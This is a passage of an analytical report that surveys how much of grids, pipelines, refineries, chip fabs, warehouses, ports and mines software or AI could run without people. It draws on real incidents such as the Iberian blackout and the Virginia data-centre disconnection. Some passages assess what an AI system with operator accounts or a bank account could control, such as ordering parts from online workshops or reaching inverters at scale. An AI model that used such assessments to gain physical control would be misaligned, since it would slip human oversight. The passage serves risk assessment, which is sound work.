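Suppose a power line serves 3,000 homes. Three remotely controllable switches divide it into four sections of 750 homes each, and a fourth switch, normally open, connects its far end to a neighbouring line. When a tree falls on the second section, the breaker at the substation opens and all 3,000 homes lose power. Software uses measurements of the electric current to locate the fault, opens the switches on either side of it, and then closes the breaker and the switch at the far end. Within a minute or two, 2,250 homes have power again. The other 750 have to wait for a crew to cut the tree away.

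A utility could have hundreds of hand-operated switches and still reconnect most customers from its control room after a typical fault, if a few motorised switches were in the right places. An assessor should therefore ask what share of customers the control room could reconnect, as well as what share of substations and switches it can operate. The share of customers won't hold in a bad storm, when trees may hit every section of a line and the neighbouring line too. Restoring power then depends on how many crews and spare poles the utility can find and whether the roads are open.

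The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counted 118.7 million smart electricity meters in 2021, or 72% of all meters. EIA's *Nearly half of all U.S. electricity customers have smart meters* put the number at about 71 million at the end of 2016, covering 47% of customers. Spencer Jones (2024), in *120 million smart meters in US in 2022*, reports an industry projection of 142 million for 2026. Rural cooperatives adopted smart meters early because driving between scattered homes to read meters is expensive. NRECA's *AMI Deployment Update* (2026), using EIA data, reports that smart meters made up 87% of cooperatives' meters in 2024, up from 48% in 2013.

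A meter counts as smart if it communicates in both directions. Many smart meters also contain a switch that lets the utility cut off a home remotely, for example when a tenant moves out, but not all do. The number of smart meters is therefore only an upper limit on how many customers a utility could disconnect through them. The share of electricity it could cut off this way is smaller than the share of customers, because factories and other large users generally draw too much current for a switch inside a meter.

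### Solar inverters and batteries

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts into alternating current for the grid. An inverter has no heavy rotor or steam valve, so its response to a change in voltage or frequency depends on its software and settings.

Household inverters often connect through the home's internet router to the manufacturer's cloud service. The owner can see the day's output on a phone, and the manufacturer can diagnose faults, update the software and often change settings. A grid operator may have no access. An internet scan can easily miss these inverters, as it can other cloud-connected equipment.

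One such service can control a large amount of capacity. At 5 kilowatts each, half a million household inverters have a combined capacity of 2.5 gigawatts. Spain lost that much generation in the run-up to its April 2025 blackout, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025). A faulty update sent to half a million inverters on a sunny day could in principle remove a similar amount.

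A country's total solar capacity is a poor guide to how much of it inverter manufacturers can control. Some inverters have never been online, some online services only display readings, and the operators of large solar farms often have their own control systems. The manufacturers know how many inverters they can reach, so an assessor would have to ask them, and should ask separately how many they can read data from, change settings on and switch off.

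### Data centres in Virginia, July 2026

Automatic equipment can disturb a whole grid without anyone intending it. Just before 8 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it, causing a short circuit. Dominion Energy, the local utility, presented its preliminary findings with Wharton (2026) in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Dominion thinks the sleeve overheated because somebody had not tightened the bolts correctly.

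The breakers worked as designed. They cut off the line within two or three cycles of the current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, then closed again automatically, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault had not cleared, so they opened again. After two more attempts to close, they locked open.

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Their equipment monitors the grid's voltage and switches to backup power if it becomes abnormal. After one fault on the grid, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched within 24 seconds. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which led data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to switch about a minute later. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, the chair of its operating committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, objected that the fault was an ordinary one and that data centres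 should have stayed connected.

PJM's total load dropped by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%, slightly less than the two waves combined. Its exports to neighbouring grids rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 megawatts in half a minute, and the frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reports that sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far as Chicago. In northern Virginia, people noticed flickering lights and strange noises from their refrigerators.

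Automatic equipment also helped bring the grid back to normal. Reactive power is the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that goes back and forth without delivering any energy. Supplying it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Some of Dominion's capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, disconnected automatically when the voltage got too high, and nearby generators absorbed more reactive power. Operators in PJM's control room did the rest by telling power stations to produce less and calling on other equipment to lower the voltage. The area control error was back within limits in nine minutes, against the 30 that the rules allow, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

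PJM also has a procedure for asking large customers to switch to their own generators. ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organisation, reports that on 2 July PJM warned these customers that it might ask them to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, though in the end they didn't have to. Three weeks later, their equipment switched in far less than 15 minutes, without a request from PJM.

Two similar events, in July 2024 and February 2025, had each involved about 1,500 megawatts. In September, PJM (2026) proposed requiring large customers to stay connected through ordinary faults, and it wants existing sites to change their settings to comply. A map of a grid's automation should therefore include large customers' equipment, even though the grid operator can't control it.

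### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, nine months after the first of those Virginia events, automatic disconnections blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal. According to Bialek (2026), 55 million people lost power in Europe's largest blackout since Italy's in 2003.

In the half hour beforehand, power flows in the European grid had started to swing back and forth. Spanish and French control-room operators calmed the swings by switching in extra lines and reducing the flow from Spain to France. This also raised the voltage in Spain, because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power.

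Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, operators in Spain switched the reactors manually and had disconnected some of them when the voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. "Manually" probably means an operator had to decide and send a command, rather than drive to a substation. If so, software could have done this step.

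An earlier decision may have mattered too. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, the Spanish operator assessed the grid's security and decided that the grid didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

At 12:32:57, an overvoltage device disconnected a transformer in Granada that was feeding 355 megawatts into the grid. The voltage on the transformer's high-voltage side was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. Solar plants in Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts went offline 19 seconds later, and about 930 megawatts of wind and solar power in five provinces followed almost immediately. These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so as they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Many wind and solar plants couldn't help lower the voltage because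 they kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output, whatever the voltage. One inverter company reported that small household units were also disconnecting.

The frequency then fell, and automatic systems began disconnecting customers, which is the standard response to a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage, and it tends to raise voltage further. At 12:33:21 protection devices disconnected the alternating-current lines to France, and the rest of Europe kept its power. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer in Granada tripped, the Iberian grid had collapsed.

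Automatic control of the reactors might have delayed the blackout. But the panel also found that many generators' protection settings didn't meet the requirements or didn't suit the grid, so some of Spain's existing automation made things worse. The panel concluded that the blackout had no single cause.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. A station capable of a "black start" has its own supply, often batteries or a diesel engine. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because they need little power to open a gate and let the water in. Operators use such a station to energise one line and connect a few customers, wait for the frequency to settle, and then add more stations and customers. This creates a small separate grid, or island. Before joining two islands, operators must match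 their frequencies and voltages.

ENTSO-E (2025) published the main steps of the restart soon after the blackout. The table adds details from Red Eléctrica, the trade publications PAC World and Power Peak Digest, and the Spanish government's inquiry.

| Time in Spain (an hour ahead of Portugal) | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:35 and 12:43 | Portugal requests black starts at two power stations |
| 12:43–12:44 | The first Spanish substation and a line from France come back to life |
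| 13:04 | Spain reconnects to Morocco |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black starts |
| 13:35 | A second connection to France comes back, in the east |
| 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two stations start, after earlier attempts fail |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal comes back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's high-voltage grid is complete |
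| About 04:00 | Spain's high-voltage grid is complete |
| 07:00 | Spain has restored 99.95% of demand |
| 14:36 | The restoration phase in the Spanish inquiry ends |

Spain had neighbours with working grids, so it could draw power from France about ten minutes after the collapse. Portugal's only neighbour was Spain, so it had to rely on its two black-start stations, and the first was not running until about three and a half hours after the first request. In Spain, some lines disconnected repeatedly during the restart, and heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that it took until 10 p.m. to reconnect almost half of the supply area.

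Much of this work consists of commands that software could send, such as those to start a turbine or close a breaker. The harder parts are deciding what to try next when a station fails to start or a line won't stay connected, and sending someone to find out why.

Remote commands also need working communications, and phone masts and substations run on batteries when the grid is down. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the expert panel, considers the recovery fairly quick but recommends more black-start tests and telecommunications that keep working for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*. In a blackout in Chile, repeated failures of the supervisory control system delayed a restart that took more than 18 hours, the local news site La Batalla reports, citing a minister. A similar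 blackout there in 2011 lasted about three hours. An assessor should therefore find out how long batteries last at each site operators would need to command during a restart.

### Pipelines, water and heat

Other networks give people more time because they store some of what they deliver. A long gas pipeline holds enough compressed gas that a stopped compressor may not cause a shortage for hours. A water tower can supply a town for much of a day, and the hot water in a district heating network takes hours to cool.

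On a gas pipeline, compressors push the gas along and regulators reduce its pressure before it reaches homes. Regulators are mostly automatic, and many work by springs and gas pressure, without electronics. Staff in a control room can start and stop many of the compressors and close some of the main valves from hundreds of miles away. Oil pipelines work much the same way, with pumps instead of compressors, and software detects leaks by comparing the flow in with the flow out. An operator usually decides whether an alarm is real. Crews inspect the pipe by loading an instrumented device into one end and retrieving it at the other, and they dig up the pipe to repair any damage the device finds.

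Restoring gas can take far more labour than restoring electricity. If a local gas network loses pressure, pilot lights go out, and gas could leak into homes when the pressure returns. Technicians therefore have to visit every building to shut off the supply, then return after the repair to check and relight the appliances. For 10,000 homes, two visits of 20 minutes each add up to about 6,700 hours of work, or more than eight days for 100 technicians working eight-hour shifts. If the meters have valves that a control room can close remotely, technicians can skip the first visit, but somebody still has to check the appliances.

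In waterworks, wells, treatment plants and pumping stations like those in Guelph are far more automated than the pipes under the streets. When a main bursts, pressure sensors may reveal the problem within minutes, but a pump set to maintain a certain pressure may work harder and feed the leak. An operator can stop the pump remotely, but someone usually has to find the right valves under the road and close them by hand to isolate the broken section. A crew then has to dig up the pipe to repair it.

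District heating networks pump hot water from a central plant to many buildings. In each building, a heat exchanger passes the heat to the radiators, and a small controller adjusts a valve according to the outdoor temperature. The network operator can often read these controllers remotely and sometimes change their setpoints. If the remote connection fails, the buildings generally stay warm because the controllers keep working locally. People still have to repair leaking pipes, maintain the boilers and, at plants that burn wood or waste, bring in the fuel and take away the ash.

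All of these networks depend to some extent on electricity. Some gas compressors burn gas from their own pipeline, but others have electric motors, and gas-fired power stations need the pipeline. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts shut down gas facilities that were supplying power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. Before assuming that a gas-fired power station can run unattended for a long time because its fuel arrives by pipe, an assessor should check what powers the compressors.

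## Factories, refineries and chip plants

Oil refineries and chemical plants are much like pipelines and waterworks. Liquids and gases flow through fixed equipment, pumps and valves handle nearly all the movement, and the plant can make the same products day and night for months. Factories that make separate objects, such as cars or phones, are harder to automate. A person or robot has to pick up each part, turn it the right way round and put it into a machine, and a new product may need new tools and grippers.

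### What refinery operators still do

A refinery heats crude oil and sends it into a distillation column, a tall tower that separates the oil's components by boiling point. Control loops hold the temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near their setpoints. Board operators watch these loops on screens in a control room, and field operators work outside among the equipment.

According to Rigzone's *What are the duties of a plant operator in oil refining?* (2025), board operators also carry out start-ups, shutdowns and changes such as switching to a different feed. Field operators do the physical work for them. The *Petroleum Pump System Operators, Refinery Operators, and Gaugers* page of O*NET OnLine, a US occupational database, lists tasks such as telling other workers by radio to open and close valves, drawing samples, tightening pipe connections and wiping up spills. Half of the workers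 surveyed called their job highly automated, and 87% said they were outdoors in all weather every day. An AI system with a board operator's account could do much of the screen work, but it would need someone outside to carry out its radio instructions.

Some of the valves that matter most in an emergency can only be operated by hand. *Remote Isolation of Process Equipment* (2024), from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, reviews six accidents that got worse because nobody could shut off the flow from a safe distance. When propane caught fire at a Texas refinery in 2007, the flames kept field operators from reaching the hand valves, and the control room couldn't stop the propane because the unit had no remotely operable shut-off valves.

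The study also describes a 1975 fire in Philadelphia, where firefighters pushed a rowboat through hot oil, foam and water to reach a valve on a leaking tank. In 2019 a pipe ruptured at the same refinery, in a unit that still had no remotely operated valves able to stop the release. CSB's *Board Action Report* (2026) records that the American Petroleum Institute revised its guidance on such valves in May 2026. Revising the guidance doesn't add motors to old valves, so an assessor should ask which leaks operators could stop from the control room.

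### Starting up and shutting down

Operators do much more by hand when a plant is starting up. CSB's *After Katrina* (2005), a bulletin for plants restarting after the hurricane, says staff have to establish stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures while many other activities are going on, and they run many automatic systems under manual control. Engineers generally tune control loops for normal operation, so a loop that works well on a full, hot column may work badly on one that is cold and nearly empty.

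After maintenance, workers typically remove the steel plates they bolted into pipes to isolate the equipment. They drive out the air, check for leaks and set the hand valves. Board operators then bring in material and heat it gradually, switching control loops to automatic as conditions settle. Software can run much of this heating and filling if the valves it needs have actuators and the workers outside have finished their preparation.

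A restart after damage involves more physical work. The Katrina bulletin tells staff to look for tanks that have floated off their foundations, water trapped in insulation and debris in furnaces, and to test electric motors for faults. Cameras and sensors could help with some of these inspections, but someone would still have to dry out or replace a flooded motor.

Start-ups are also dangerous. Three of the 38 significant accidents that the CSB investigated from 1998 to September 2005 happened while continuous processes were starting up, and those three killed 22 people. A later CSB digest cites an industry estimate that accidents are five times as frequent during start-up as in normal operation, though the estimate is based on a 1992 review of large losses.

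One accident in the digest occurred in 2008, when a pesticide unit in West Virginia exploded while restarting after a control system upgrade, killing two workers. Staff had not tested and calibrated the equipment beforehand, and the operators had too little training on the new controls. An AI system might need less training, but it would depend just as much on someone calibrating the instruments.

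A plant may still need attention after it shuts down. In 2002, workers at a Mississippi chemical plant shut down a distillation column with 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical still inside. Steam leaked through hand valves and heated the chemical, and the column exploded five weeks after the shutdown. Assessors should therefore estimate how long a plant can safely sit idle without people, as well as how long it can run.

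### AI that controls process equipment directly

Most process loops use a method called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If *e* is the difference between the setpoint and the measurement, the controller's output is

*K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (the accumulated total of *e* over time) + *K*₃ × (the rate of change of *e*),

where engineers choose the three constants. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict what will happen and adjusts the setpoints of the PID loops.

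Neither method worked well enough on one distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points, using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disrupt this process by changing the air temperature. Operators therefore set two key valves by hand, around the clock.

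Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, reports that AI took over this work for 35 days in January and February 2022. Its engineers first built a simulator of the plant, where a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves by trial and error, learned to control the valves. Before the AI got direct control, the engineers checked its method against past and live data, and operators entered its suggested valve positions themselves. The plant kept its interlocks and emergency shutdown devices during the run. The butadiene met the plant's standards, and the people monitoring the run essentially didn't have to intervene.

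The operators were nervous at first. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes a plant employee who got several calls during the trial from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They could have gone back to the ordinary controls at any time.

An improved version started work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. It ran for almost a year before the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it, according to Yokogawa (2023). It has cut the steam used by 40% and is now a routine part of operations. People had tried and failed to automate this job by other means, so this is strong evidence that software can take over some of a board operator's hardest work. But the job is only to control two valves on one column. During the 35 days, the AI controlled only those valves, and the plant had a crew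 throughout.

Later projects cover more equipment. Yokogawa (2025) describes several AI agents that together control the removal of acidic gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. A liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs the gases. In early results, amine and steam use fell 10–15%, electricity use fell about 5%, and operators intervened manually far less often.

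The US company Honeywell (2026) has demonstrated what it calls an autonomous control room at a petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi. In several pilots, the system predicted problems an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm. Honeywell planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026. The company expects each operator to be able to oversee more of a plant, and less experienced operators to be able to do the work of veterans. Control-room crews could therefore shrink considerably, while field crews stay much the same.

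### Counting factory robots

Factories that make separate objects often use industrial robots, mostly programmable arms that weld, paint, lift or assemble. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports 4,664,000 in operation worldwide in 2024. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the federation's September 2026 summary of the next edition, puts the 2025 total at 5 million, up 9%.

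Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 354,000 of them in China. The number in service grew by about 340,000 to 420,000, depending on how the federation rounded its figures, so roughly a third of the new robots made up for old ones leaving service.

People often compare countries by robot density, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) defines in *World Robotics Industrial Robots* as the number of robots in operation per 10,000 employees. The IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) reports that robot density in manufacturing in 2024 was 267 in Western Europe, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. Asia's figure is the lowest of the three, even though China alone had more than 2 million robots, because Asia also has a huge number of factory workers.

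Robot density doesn't measure the share of tasks that machines do. Western Europe's figure works out at one robot for every 37 employees. If each robot does the work of *k* people, robots do

267*k* / (10,000 + 267*k*)

of the work that people and robots do between them. That is under 3% if *k* is 1 and nearly 12% if *k* is 5, and the density figure gives no clue to *k*.

The measure also leaves out every machine that isn't a robot. A refinery could run almost entirely on control loops and have a robot density of zero, and a bottling line can fill thousands of bottles an hour without a robot arm. Changes in staffing can distort it too. A car plant with 500 robots and 5,000 employees has a density of 1,000. If it transfers 1,000 cleaners and drivers to an outside contractor, its density rises to 1,250, though the same people and machines still do the same work.

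### Factories with the lights off

A "lights-out" factory can run with nobody on the production floor. The usual example is Fanuc, a Japanese company that makes robots and machine controls. Since the early 2000s it has used robots to build robots at its plant near Mount Fuji, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. An assessor judging such a claim needs to know who loads the machines, who repairs them and who reprograms them for a new product.

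Machining, or cutting metal to shape, is one of the easier processes to run unattended, and a machine can work through the night if people prepare it during the day. Suppose a milling machine has 24 pallets, each holding a block of metal that takes 50 minutes to cut. A full set lasts 20 hours. If a cutting tool wears out after 15 hours and there is no spare, the machine stops. With a spare in its magazine, the machine can run for the full 20 hours. Someone then has to remove the finished parts and clamp new blocks in place.

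Assembly is harder, because a part that is slightly out of place can jam the line. A line of 40 automatic stations that makes one product every ten seconds performs 14,400 operations an hour. If each operation succeeds 99.99% of the time, the line still jams about 1.4 times an hour. Running unattended for 30 days would take about 10 million operations, so the line would need either extremely reliable stations or a way to clear its own jams. Fanuc's 30 days are more plausible because its line makes large products slowly, about 50 robots a day according to early press reports.

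The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened a highly automated phone factory in Beijing in 2024, with a planned output of 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. Some press reports gave the rate as one every second, which would be more than 31 million a year. Xiaomi claims full automation only for the key processes, not for every task on the site. The phones' screens, batteries and chips come from other factories, which have their own staff.

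Even if a factory like this needed no routine loading, people would still have to change the grippers, adjust the cameras and test the line when a new phone model brought new parts. Software can send a new program to every robot in seconds, so the physical part of a changeover may well take the longest.

### Inside a chip plant

Chip plants, or fabs, also work with separate objects, but the industry has made these unusually easy for machines to handle. Advanced fabs process silicon wafers that are all 300 millimetres across and carry up to 25 of them in a standard sealed pod, so the machines never have to pick up an unfamiliar shape.

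When a batch of wafers is ready for its next step, the chip plant's scheduling software sends a vehicle along a ceiling track. The vehicle lowers the pod holding the wafers onto a machine's loading port, the machine opens the pod, and a small robot arm takes out a wafer. The software selects a recipe, which is a list of settings such as gas flows, temperatures and times. Afterwards, another vehicle may take the pod to a machine that measures the result.

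The software can use these measurements to correct the next batch, which engineers call run-to-run control. For a machine that deposits a thin film, a simple version is

new time = old time × [1 + *w* × (target − measured thickness) / target],

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. If 200 seconds produced a film of 102 nanometres when the target was 100, and *w* is 0.5, the next run lasts 198 seconds. Correcting only part of the error keeps the software from overreacting to a single bad measurement. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps, often more than a thousand, and people don't have to carry the wafers between them.

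TSMC's chip fab in Arizona has about 700 pods, enough for 17,500 wafers if all were full. Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21*, citing a company video, reports that it also has around 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff. They mostly keep the machines and the building working. In fabs generally, equipment engineers and technicians clean the chambers where wafers are processed, replace worn parts and run test wafers before putting a machine back into production. Process engineers trace defects and change recipes. Other staff maintain the ultrapure water, gas, chemical and air filtration systems, and the makers of the most complicated machines send their own engineers to service them.

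Engineers can do some of a chip plant's work remotely. In *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*, Zafar cites an executive who said around 2021 that each TSMC plant had 2,000 to 5,000 machines, too many for people to schedule. The executive also said that during the pandemic only equipment engineers had to be on site, while others could oversee production from Taiwan or even the United States. Zafar's own inference is that TSMC could run the Arizona plant from Taiwan. This is plausible for scheduling and recipes, but someone in Arizona still has to open up a faulty machine, even if an engineer in Taiwan can take it out of production.

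If the Arizona plant has a number of machines in that range, it employs between 0.6 and 1.5 people per machine, though not all of them are there at once. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If all 3,000 employees rotated evenly through the shifts, about 700 would be at work at any time, though more engineers probably work during the day.

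The amount of maintenance explains much of the staffing. Suppose a fab has 3,000 machines and each needs hands-on work every two weeks. That is about 214 jobs a day, not counting unexpected breakdowns, and some of these jobs depend on experience that no manual fully records. Without technicians, the fab would probably lose machines one after another until a step that every wafer needs had no working machine left.

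### From a design file to a finished part

Software can get something made without having its own factory. Online manufacturers such as the US company Protolabs let a customer upload a 3D design and order a metal or plastic part. Xometry, another US company, passes orders to a network of independent workshops.

The ordering stage is already largely automatic. Software checks the design for problems such as walls that are too thin or inside corners too sharp for a round cutting tool. It then calculates a price, often within seconds, and the customer chooses a material and pays. For simple shapes, software can also generate the toolpaths, the movements the cutting machine will make.

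Someone then usually fetches a block of metal and clamps it in the machine. A machinist may check the toolpaths for a difficult part. The machine cuts the part, but a person may have to turn it over and clamp it again if it needs features on its underside. People often remove sharp edges, measure the part and pack it, and a courier takes it away. 3D printing doesn't require clamping a block, but workers commonly have to dig the part out of loose powder or cut away its temporary supports.

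A customer may spend five minutes on an order that takes two hours of other people's labour. An AI system with a bank account could place the same order and have physical objects made without controlling any machine, in effect by hiring people through a website. The workshop can refuse the job, and staff may review orders for items that look like weapon parts or fall under export controls.

The customer also has to assemble the parts that arrive. Circuit boards are a partial exception, because machines can place and solder most small components, and some manufacturers will make an assembled board from design files. Workers often still solder large or oddly shaped connectors by hand.

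## Warehouses, ports, mines, railways and ships

Parts ordered from a distant workshop usually pass through a warehouse or sorting centre, and sometimes a port. The metal in them may already have travelled by mine truck, train and ship. Software plans most of these journeys and drives some of the vehicles, but people still do much of the loading, fastening and repairing.

### A parcel in an Amazon warehouse

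Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots and over 1.5 million employees, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人*, 2026). Koetsier (*Amazon’s HR Leader on How Robots Will Work With Humans*, 2026) suggests it may have as many as 1.5 million robots. Most other operators have far fewer. For example, German company DHL's warehousing division had about 7,500 in 2025.

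When goods arrive at one of Amazon's robotic sites, workers typically put them into the compartments of tall shelving units called pods, and software records where each item is. After a customer places an order, the software sends a Hercules robot, a flat machine on wheels, to drive under the right pod, lift it and carry it to a worker. A Hercules can carry up to 1,250 pounds (about 570 kilograms), according to EMARKETER's *Robots may outnumber humans on Amazon's warehouse floors in the not-too-distant future*. The worker puts the item in a bin for packing. Machines pack some orders and people pack the rest. Pegasus robots, which have small conveyor belts on top, handle individual parcels, and Proteus robots move heavy carts of orders.

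Software chooses nearly every move in this sequence, including those of the worker, who follows a screen that shows which item to take. Robots have mainly taken over the walking and carrying. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses* reports that robots help with 75% of Amazon's deliveries. Their share of the work can be lower, because a parcel can count as robot-assisted even if a person stowed, picked and packed everything in it.

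Even a very automated site can need a lot of handwork. Stroh (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* that the company's warehouse in Kent, Washington, can handle more than a million items a day. If a person needed ten seconds to pick each item, picking a million would take about 2,800 hours, or roughly 350 eight-hour shifts, not counting packing.

Picking is hard to automate because the items vary so much. A bag of rice sags when a gripper lifts it, clear plastic can be hard for a camera to detect, and a thin book may be wedged between two boxes. Amazon's Vulcan robot uses a sense of touch to deal with some of these problems. Amazon said in 2025 that Vulcan could handle about three quarters of the types of item in its warehouses. The company announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025, but had stopped using it in operations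 by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

Injury records also suggest that people now do less lifting and more repetitive picking. A study in *ILR Review*, summarised by 凤凰网, found 40% fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries of the kind linked to repetitive movement.

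Variety also makes packing hard to automate. A machine can wrap a paperback quickly, but a broom or a potted plant may need someone to find a suitable box and pad it. People also clear blockages, such as when an item falls out of a pod into the robots' path. The person who walks in to pick it up wears a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down.

The robots also need maintenance. An Amazon executive says in Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* that the company's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, which has eight robotic systems, needs 30% more reliability, maintenance and engineering staff. Amazon has an interest in stressing the jobs robots create, and Entrepreneur cites an analysis showing that the company's average number of employees per facility has fallen. Both can be true if the new technicians replace a larger number of other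 workers.

### A container from ship to truck

Shipping containers are much easier for machines to handle than loose goods. Nearly all of them have standard fittings at the corners, so a crane can lock onto one whatever is inside. The table shows a typical route through a highly automated terminal.

| Step | What decides the move | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Unfasten the steel rods that hold containers on deck | A work plan | Workers, by hand |
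| Lift the container off the ship | Software sets the order | A crane, with a driver in its cab or in an office |
| Remove the locks from its bottom corners | A fixed routine | Workers, by hand at most terminals |
| Carry it to the storage yard | Software | A driverless vehicle |
| Stack it | Software | An automatic crane |
| Lower it onto a truck | Software, often with a remote operator for the last few inches | An automatic crane |
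| Check the truck out at the gate | Software, with a clerk for mismatches | The truck driver |

Few container terminals are automated. *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, counts 76 automated terminals among about 850 of relevant size, or 9%. Fifty automate only the stacking of containers in the yard. The other 26 also automate transport between the quay and the yard, and some of these have automatic or remotely controlled quay cranes.

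*Port Infrastructure* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found automated cargo-handling equipment at four of the ten largest US container ports and at nine of ten foreign ports. These figures can make automation look more common than it is, because GAO chose the foreign ports from the world's 21 busiest and counted a port if just one of its terminals had such equipment. Busy ports have more reason to automate. One person GAO interviewed estimated that a terminal would have to handle the equivalent of at least 2.5 to 3 million 20-foot containers a year to earn a return on the investment, which is more than most US ports handle.

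Remotely controlled cranes still need drivers, but they work at a screen in an office instead of in a cab high above the quay. In a storage yard, one operator can often serve several cranes, since each needs help only for the last few inches of a move or when something goes wrong. An AI system with the operator's account could send the same commands, but it would have to judge the container's position through the same cameras, and rain or fog can obscure their view when a driver in the cab could still see. Two terminal operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years.

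The main manual work at the quay is handling twistlocks, metal fittings that lock the corners of stacked containers together. According to World Port Development, lashers fit and remove rods and chains on board the ship, while conemen remove twistlocks from containers that have come off it. Unloading 2,000 containers from a ship's deck could mean removing 8,000 twistlocks, usually while a crane works overhead.

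Machines can do part of the work of securing containers. ICHCA's *KALP GmbH Automatic Lashing Platform* (2026), a manufacturer's entry for a safety award run with the cargo-handling association ICHCA, describes a platform that uses the container's weight to insert and remove twistlocks. German terminals put it into operation in 2021 and 2024. The manufacturer's claim that it is the only fully automatic system on the market is doubtful, because Fraunhofer CML's *SIM-TWIST* (2025) shows several others, including one at New Qianwan terminal in China. A rival design, described in ICHCA's *AutoLash Corner Casting and Ship-to-Shore Spreader* (2026), builds the locks into the containers. Its maker was still seeking a first trial of the prototype when it entered the same competition. Neither design removes the lashing rods on board.

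### Driverless trucks in mines

Driverless vehicles work well in open-pit mines because the owner controls the roads, decides who may enter, and needs the trucks to repeat the same few trips all day. Dispatch software assigns each truck a shovel and a dumping point. The truck uses satellite positioning to follow a digital map and stops if its sensors detect an obstacle.

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. A year earlier, the count was 3,832, and Mining Technology reported a forecast of nearly 5,000 by the end of 2030. The industry seems to have passed that number more than four years early, although the 2026 count includes trucks that are only ready for autonomy and may still have drivers.

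Most mining machines still have a driver or operator on board. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) puts autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely driven machines at 4.2% of the world's main mining trucks, loaders and surface drills. In Australia, well over 10% of haul trucks are autonomous or autonomous-ready.

Mines often keep driverless and staffed trucks apart. At the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, 33 trucks run without drivers and seven staffed ones work in a separate area, according to Pitts (2026). People still commonly operate the shovels that load driverless trucks and the bulldozers that clear spilled rock from their roads. They also refuel the trucks and change their tyres.

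The mining company Rio Tinto runs its autonomous trucks, trains and drills in Western Australia from a centre in Perth that is staffed day and night, according to its job notice *Perth based roles* (2026). It also needs people in the pits. *Pit Patroller* (2026) advertises a job at Gudai-Darri, the company's most technologically advanced mine, where even the water carts are autonomous. Pit patrollers typically inspect the haul roads and get stopped trucks moving again.

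Infrequent stoppages can add up to steady work across a fleet. If each truck needs someone to come out once every 200 hours, a fleet of 33 needs a callout about every six hours. The other trucks can keep going in the meantime, unless the stopped one is blocking the only road out of the pit.

Manufacturers are trying to automate some of the upkeep too. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) describes a concept drill from the Swedish company Sandvik that has no cab and uses a robotic arm to change its own drill bits. If the arm works in service, it will take over a recurring task that driverless operation alone still leaves to people.

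### Ore trains and metros

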